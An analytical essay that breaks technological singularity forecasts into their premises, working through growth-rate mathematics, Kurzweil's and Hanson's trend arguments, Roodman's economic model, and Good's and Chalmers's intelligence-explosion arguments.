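# The load-bearing claims of technological singularity forecasting

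## What a singularity forecast claims and which premises it needs

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machine intelligence improves so fast and changes so much that human history stops following its past pattern. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had talked of technology approaching an "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have since argued over whether to expect one. The forecast combines several claims, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one. Some of these claims are load-bearing, meaning that the forecast fails or loses most of its support without them.

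The best-known statement of the forecast is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in 2023 without such a system, but 2030 is still about four years away.

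Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Once such minds drove progress, they would also build better minds, taking less time with each improvement. Vinge drew here on the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines designing better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge saw four ways such minds might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

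He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep it going. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. So Vinge's forecast already depended on machines taking over the work of improving machines.

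### A quantity, its acceleration and a break

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the forecast, builds on their work to make the forecast precise enough to test. He defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

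Writers choose very different quantities. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) lists intelligence, the amount of computation a dollar buys, economic growth, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of matter. Thorstad's target is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. The choice affects what the evidence supports. Anyone who infers a rise in machine intelligence from a fall in the price of computation needs to argue for the link between them.

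Thorstad quotes two advocates, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for whom the break requires a machine at least 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than a human. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is unclear what "1,000 times more intelligent" means. But if the break requires a gap of anything like this size, a short burst of acceleration is not enough, and growth has to stay fast until machines reach that level.

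Eden adds superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, as a separate element of the definition. The 2012 version had left it out as already implied. In practice, people can accept some elements and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the break, arguing that on a cosmic scale this step matters no more than earlier leaps in complexity.

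### Several conclusions under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity". One is the moment when accelerating technological change starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Another is progress that becomes infinite at a definite date, which Sandberg says few if any writers consider plausible.

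The word "singularity" itself suggests that last reading. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, traces it to the mathematical term for a growth rate that goes to infinity. In an earlier text, reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Vinge instead used the image of the centre of a black hole, impenetrable to anyone outside. He meant that nobody could foresee what came next, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Sandberg complains that people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume the mathematical meaning.

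For AI, the conclusions that travel under the name differ a good deal in strength:

- AI progress speeds up because AI systems help with the research.
- The speed-up sustains itself, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.
- Years of AI progress happen in months or less, which is the usual loose sense of "intelligence explosion".
- Superintelligence arrives.
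- The economy is transformed, with world output growing by perhaps 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

These developments don't necessarily lead to or depend on one another. Decades of ordinary human research could produce superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. Vast numbers of AI workers, each no better than a competent person, could transform the economy without superintelligence. And AI research could accelerate dramatically inside a few laboratories while most of the economy changed little.

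### When growth runs away

The argument over acceleration turns on a small piece of mathematics. Let A stand for the level of the technology, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^p

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent p sets how strongly the current level affects that speed. With time in years, A grows as follows.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
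|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

At p = 1.5 the curve reaches infinity at year 2, which is called a finite-time singularity. This happens because each doubling of A takes only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first takes 0.59 years, the next 0.41, then 0.29, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. When p is 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so A keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

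The equation can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe growth will become infinite. Some economists rule out exponents above 1 in advance because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can fit growth well for a while and then break down near the critical date, as factors outside the model take over. On this reading, the curve indicates that the system's behavior will change abruptly, but the equation doesn't describe what comes after.

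"Accelerating" is ambiguous, because exponential growth adds a larger amount every year but at a constant percentage rate. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume growth that is faster than exponential. In an example Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

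The exponent p is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 per cent more land gives a farmer 0.6 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to land is 0.6. In the equation above, raising A by 1 per cent raises the speed of improvement by about p per cent. If p is above 1, the speed rises by a larger percentage than A does, so the growth rate of A climbs.

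*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI, taking A to be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure in the paper, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. We can't infer p from that record alone, because AI companies also added researchers and computing power throughout. Estimating p requires knowing how A would grow if those inputs stayed constant.

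In the basic model, efficiency affects further improvement by two paths. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If, to use invented numbers, 1 per cent more efficiency gives 2 per cent more capability, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.4 per cent, the loop contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the direct path adds 0.3, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates by itself. If the link from capability to research were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and progress would gradually slow. A small error in measuring one link can therefore reverse the forecast.

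### What "recursive self-improvement" can mean

People most often call this "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help make better AI systems, which contribute more to the next round. Cunningham and colleagues found that writers use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others use it to mean that improvement is accelerating, whether or not humans are still involved. Cunningham and colleagues set out four narrower terms instead.

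| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow | Whether the loop is strong enough to matter |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies actually replace the researchers, and whether progress then accelerates |
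| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | What happens as real limits approach |

Their "intelligence explosion" is the strict mathematical one. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies it to rapid and accelerating AI progress. An explosion in the strict sense also requires more than self-sustaining acceleration, because a growth rate can keep rising forever without technology reaching infinity in finite time, if the elasticity falls towards 1 quickly enough as the technology advances.

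Writers most often skip the step from automation to acceleration. A company could automate all its AI research and still see progress slow down if each discovery made the next much harder to find. In the economists' models, machines that can design better machines lead to an explosion only if the elasticities are large enough, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

### Taking the premises away one at a time

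A full singularity forecast, from AI research through to a transformed world, draws on six premises:

- AI can do AI research.
- The gains from that research outrun diminishing returns.
- No scarce input stops the loop.
- There is much room above human ability.
- The change is fast.
- Capability turns into economic change.

To find out how much weight each one carries, remove it and ask which conclusions survive.

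Suppose AI systems become excellent at law and accountancy but stay poor at choosing and running AI experiments. Human researchers would then still set the pace of AI progress, and the usual mechanism of an intelligence explosion, AI speeding up AI research, would be missing. Superintelligence could still arrive at that pace, and the economy could still change a great deal. A slower feedback loop would also remain, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates in individual AI companies.

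If AI does all the research but diminishing returns hold p at 0.5, there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains can still be large. Suppose automation multiplies the speed of improvement by ten and nothing else runs short. A then rises a hundredfold in 1.8 years before its growth rate falls back to its starting value. Without automation, A would have risen less than fourfold in the same time. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to show that little will happen.

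A scarce input can stall even a loop that began well above the threshold. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, then even if AI makes that process free, the total cost halves and stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". Their list of possible bottlenecks, inputs that limit the result however plentiful everything else becomes, includes human labour, data and computing power for experiments. Which of these limits the loop depends on how many stages of AI production it includes. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of explosion: one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The loops that include chips have longer delays because building a chip factory takes longer than training a model, but they could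 still accelerate where software alone could not.

If minds could not become much more capable than humans, a singularity forecast could not include superintelligence. It could still include something like Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. A workforce of fast, cheap, human-level minds could still transform the economy.

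Speed follows only partly from the other premises. If p stays at 1.5 but the whole process runs at a tenth of the pace, A reaches 400 at year 19 instead of year 1.9. Growth is just as explosive in the mathematical sense, but societies get about two decades to adjust instead of two years. The slower process still leads to superintelligence and a transformed economy, but it weakens the claim of a sudden break and any forecast that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, will be short.

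AI progress may not speed up economic growth even if all the earlier premises are true. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind. Progress could therefore be fast in software, mathematics and other fields where a machine can check its own answers, but slow in messier work. Such progress would not imply output growth of 30 per cent a year.

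### Three schools, three sets of premises

Few writers rely on all six premises equally. *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts writers into schools and gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Accelerating Change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. This depends on past trends continuing. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind and, in the strong version, absolutely unpredictable. It requires that intelligence can go well beyond human ability and that there is some way to get there, but it doesn't require a particular growth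 curve. The Intelligence Explosion school, where Yudkowsky places Good and himself, depends on machines improving machines and on the gains outpacing diminishing returns. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Evidence can therefore undermine one school without undermining another. Proof that returns to AI research diminish steeply would badly damage the Intelligence Explosion school but leave Vinge's point about unpredictability almost unaffected, since a superhuman mind would be just as hard to predict if it took a century to build.

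A forecaster also can't simply combine the schools. Yudkowsky complained that their core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can make that prediction if Vinge's strong claim is right, and progress will be far faster than predicted if the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is right.

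## The case from historical trends

Accelerating Change, the school that Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, makes the fewest assumptions about machines. Its members observe that growth in technology or economic output has sped up repeatedly over a long period, and they expect it to keep speeding up. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on world output, lists how long each doubling took after AD 0: 1,000 years, then about 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that had already lasted longer when the post was written. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the growth rate of the previous millennium would have missed the Industrial Revolution. People who now expect growth of about 3 per cent a year for the rest of this century could be making the same mistake.

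### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known version of this argument is Ray Kurzweil's. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces better tools for making the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years, major changes in animal bodies took tens of millions, and Homo sapiens took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread within a few years. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the process further.

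Kurzweil answers the objection that growth runs into limits by arguing that engineers switch to a new method when an old one stops improving. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century machines, from electromechanical calculators to integrated-circuit computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

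His mathematical model is short. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant. This is the case p = 1 in the growth equation introduced earlier, so every doubling takes the same time. To make the doublings shorten, he adds spending on computers, N, which he assumes also grows exponentially:

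dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate of W is now cN, which rises with spending. W follows a double exponential, which eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite. He thinks the singularity will look like a rupture only to people with our present abilities.

Kurzweil assumes p = 1 rather than estimating it from data. All the acceleration in his model comes from growth in N, the spending on computers. If that spending stopped growing, the model would produce an ordinary exponential.

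Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a brain to turn computing power into dates. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049. He allowed extra years for software because hardware alone is not enough, and he hoped to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. He arrived at 2029 for human-level AI, a prediction that the publisher of his latest book credits to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

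The year 2045 comes from a further multiplication in the 2005 book. Kurzweil estimated that by then $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of all human brains, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his conclusion that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with these machines.

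Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and it is too early to judge 2045. He set a demanding standard for 2029, an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", and no system had met it by October 2026. His hardware forecast is easier to check. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and did about 8 × 10^13 standard operations a second, or around eight times as many at the low precision that AI models can use. In 2023, $1,000 therefore bought between a fiftieth and a four-hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil predicted. He calculates that an error of a factor of 100 moves his dates by six years or less, but this holds only if computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as he projects.

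Kurzweil's other forecasts have a mixed record. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto our retinas. That didn't happen. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that computers would learn to read for themselves in the 2010s and then work through the world's literature. Language models did something very like this, only a few years late.

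### The complexity brake and the choice of milestones

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software would delay the singularity beyond the dates Kurzweil predicted. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that to get the software for human-level AI, researchers must understand the brain scientifically, duplicate one, or build an equivalent from scratch, and that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called a "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

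Kurzweil replied in *MIT Technology Review*, which had published the article, that the brain must be simpler than its wiring suggests. Its design has to fit in the genome, and he estimated that the compressed information for the brain takes up about 25 million bytes. He concluded that the trillions of connections must repeat a much smaller set of patterns, and that researchers need to learn only those patterns. His answer is incomplete, because a short program can produce something that is very hard to analyse.

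AI developers have since bypassed much of the dispute by training large networks on text and images without first understanding the brain. This is one of the routes Allen listed, building AI from scratch. Slow progress in neuroscience did little to hold them back. If Kurzweil's forecast comes true in 2029, however, it will be by a different route from the one he considered most promising. Allen's broader worry, that each advance makes the next one harder, also applies to AI research.

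The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis showed that forecasts based on historical milestones depend heavily on how the milestones are interpreted. Kurzweil's evolutionary chart plots major events against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrink steadily. But someone has to choose the events, and we know far more about the past century than about the Stone Age, so recent events are overrepresented. Kurzweil responded in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting fifteen different lists, which all showed the same pattern. This addresses the quirks of any one author's list, but not a bias that all modern authors share. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis had combined thirteen lists and preferred an S-curve to an exponential, and on his curve the pace of change had already peaked.

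### Population and the formula for doomsday

Population and economic output make better evidence than milestones, since they have units. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia. Most animals do worse when they crowd together. Humans communicate and cooperate, the three reasoned, so a larger population might master its environment better and grow faster. Their formula was

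N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. As t approaches 2026.87 the denominator approaches zero, and N goes to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date now about five weeks away. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
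| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

World population stayed ahead of the formula for a while, and Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It fell behind around 2000. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, attributes this to the model's neglect of finite resources. But growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, as the economist David Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The blog post also finds that a doomsday around 2100 fits the old data almost as well, so the original date was less certain than it looked.

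The economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation of why the curve had fitted in a 1993 paper, which used population estimates going back a million years. He combined two old ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. Simon Kuznets observed that more people produce more discoveries. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population rises in step with technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is very nearly von Foerster's formula.

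*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why population size matters so much here. A virus that acquires a useful mutation can't pass it on to viruses elsewhere, but a person with a good idea can tell everyone.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the dates in a growth curve. When the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, they cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500, the regions' level of technology did follow their land area, with Tasmania last. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, which differed in many other ways, but it gives some support to the mechanism as well as the trend.

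The same mechanism explains why population growth slowed. Once people responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, more technology no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop between the two.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In the May 2000 revision, he fitted three exponential "modes" to two million years of world output.

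| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

If another growth mode arrives and speeds growth up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's curve misses the historical data by 1.7 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best smooth curve of von Foerster's type, which reaches infinity in 2004. A smooth curve also implies that growth should keep speeding up, whereas Hanson expects it to stay steady until the next jump, so a slowdown like the one since the 1970s is much less of a problem for his model.

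Hanson's forecast rests on two transitions. He adds a third, from the growth of animal brains, but admits that it isn't directly comparable. In his final version, of December 2000, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. Growth has also fallen short of what the May 2000 version implied. Output then took about 15 years to double, not the 6.3 years of the industrial mode, and Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was in the middle of a slow transition to that mode. His equation implies growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year at the transition's midpoint in 2020, but world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, which is less than 4 per cent a year. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he still predicts a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster, but concedes that the data on early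 eras are "pretty poor".

### Roodman's model and its date

Roodman wanted to know how much of this would survive proper statistics. Leaving out some technicalities, his model is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world output, s reflects investment and δ covers depreciation. The random shocks allow for accidents of history, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. B is the elasticity of growth with respect to the size of the economy, and equals p − 1 in the earlier notation, so any B above zero sends the curve to infinity.

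Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other selections of the data give 2041 and 2060. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson translates this into a 50 per cent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. The model gives a probability of about 10^-69 that no explosion ever comes, but this is not a real-world probability because it is conditional on the model being right.

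Roodman's strongest argument is that steady growth is the kind that needs explaining. In standard growth theory, doubling all the workers and machines doubles output, and better technology raises it further. If people can use output to increase all three, growth normally accelerates or collapses. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. The record of rich countries seems to support them, since American income per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. But Roodman points out that American population growth, the most natural source of steady growth, fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent over the same two centuries. The steady growth could be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration.

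Roodman acknowledges that the model fits recent history badly. From 1960 onwards, each successive observation of world output falls lower in its predicted range. Fitting the model to population alone delays the median explosion date to 2175. The fit to output per person is worse still, with the explosion coming before 6600 BC in the typical simulated history.

He doesn't expect output to become infinite. The model leaves out limits on energy and natural resources, and it assumes that people keep investing in the same way even as the world changes. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output began to explode and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. AI might sharply increase growth, but an environmental collapse is also consistent with his results.

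### How much the early data can bear

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, objects that the early figures are too unreliable to support a smooth curve. Early population figures are estimates, and Roodman's own sources give their uncertainty as about 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 25 per cent for 1700. Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later authors often copied or adjusted earlier ones. For income, Roodman assumed a subsistence level of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and filled in many later gaps by assuming that income rose with population.

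In reply, Roodman reran the model after shifting the figures up or down, with the largest shifts in the earliest periods, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. He also argued, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel rejected B = 1, which means a growth rate strictly proportional to size, but any B above zero still leads to a singularity.

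The second reply is right about the mathematics, but the first is less convincing. Shifting all the early figures in one direction tests whether they are too high or too low overall, but Garfinkel also doubts the shape of the path between them. If growth was flat for thousands of years and then jumped, a smooth curve through a few rough points would hide the jump. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which is sympathetic to the trend argument, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration. That seems fair, since output clearly grew far faster after 1800 than before, but it is much harder to tell whether it had been accelerating smoothly for ten thousand years.

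Another objection comes from modern data, which are much better. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, the part of output that workers and machines don't account for, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. This held across countries and periods. If it continues, productivity's percentage growth rate will gradually fall. However, the finding doesn't rule out jumps in the size of the yearly increase. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that this size had changed in the more distant past, so productivity followed a series of straight lines. Like Hanson's modes, this pattern doesn't show when the next change will come or how large it will be.

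### The trend without a mechanism

This case assumes that the long acceleration will continue, or resume after its recent pause. By itself, the case doesn't require AI that improves itself, so it should persuade someone who looks only at the numbers and has no view on what drove them.

Historical data alone do little to show which growth forecast is right. Von Foerster's curve matched two thousand years of population data to within about 7 per cent, but its figure for 2020 was more than three times the actual population. Modis's S-curve, Hanson's model of sudden jumps and Roodman's accelerating curve all describe much the same past. Modis's predicts that change will slow, Hanson's that growth will hold steady and then leap, and Roodman's that growth will approach infinity around the middle of this century. To choose between them, we need some idea of why growth sped up.

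The advocates rely on such ideas. Kurzweil's law starts from the idea that tools help to build better tools, and in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he expects the acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". Kremer's feedback loop depends on population growth, and falling birth rates have broken it, but AI could restore it. A reader of *1960*, an essay about the slowdown, commented that AI systems can copy themselves, so population growth would no longer be the limit. More output would again mean more minds looking for ideas. This argument depends on the additional premise that AI can do the work of human researchers.

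Without that premise, history is still evidence against treating steady growth as the only sensible forecast. By Hanson's figures, the growth rate has twice risen more than a hundredfold, and few people alive before either change could have expected it. This record is a reason to take a third change seriously, but it gives almost no guidance on whether AI will cause one, or whether it will come in 2045 or 3000.

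## The case from machines that design better machines

Growth data leave open what would cause the next acceleration. I. J. Good proposed a cause, and his argument uses no historical data at all. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He called it ultraintelligent and reasoned as follows:

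1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

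Step 2 is nearly true by definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. If it is the best machine that people could design, it could design a better one, because it is a better designer than they are. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

This gives a series of ever better machines, but "better" may mean only slightly better. If the improvements shrink fast enough, the hundredth machine will be barely ahead of the second. Good's conclusion requires the improvements to stay large, but he writes "unquestionably" instead of arguing that they will. Six years earlier, Good (1959) was just as confident, writing in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

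Step 2 has another gap. Good compares the machine with any single person, but thousands of engineers design a computer together, using tools and knowledge from earlier engineers. A machine cleverer than any one of them could still get less done than all of them together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Good's argument needs a machine closer to that level at the start, or enough copies of a less capable one to replace the whole profession.

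### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument goes wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
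2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose limits because earlier forecasters had been much bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, in an article he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect superintelligence to arrive half a century after human-level AI.

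Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with the possibility of simulating a human brain, and also with evolution. If a blind process produced human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent life might arise on almost no planets, but anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that this worry weakens the evolutionary argument and gave that argument a secondary role.

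Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Machine learning is much closer to extendible, since developers have repeatedly produced more capable models by making them larger and improving the training methods.

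Premise 3 is Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each later AI can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The reasoning is a mathematical induction, in which all the later steps follow if the first step holds and each step leads to the next.

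Each step in the series depends on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can then design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than anything its creator could have designed. If δ is a gain of 10 per cent per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations and a thousandfold within 73.

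### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers considers what would happen if a 10 per cent gain led only to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly. Intelligence starts at 1.

| Gain in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
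| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 | 13,800 | No ceiling |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.67 | No ceiling, but a thousandfold increase takes over 10^29 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never reaches 1.22 |

In the bottom row, every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent. In the middle row, improvement has no ceiling in theory but is limited in practice. The induction fails in both cases because there is no fixed δ that every generation achieves.

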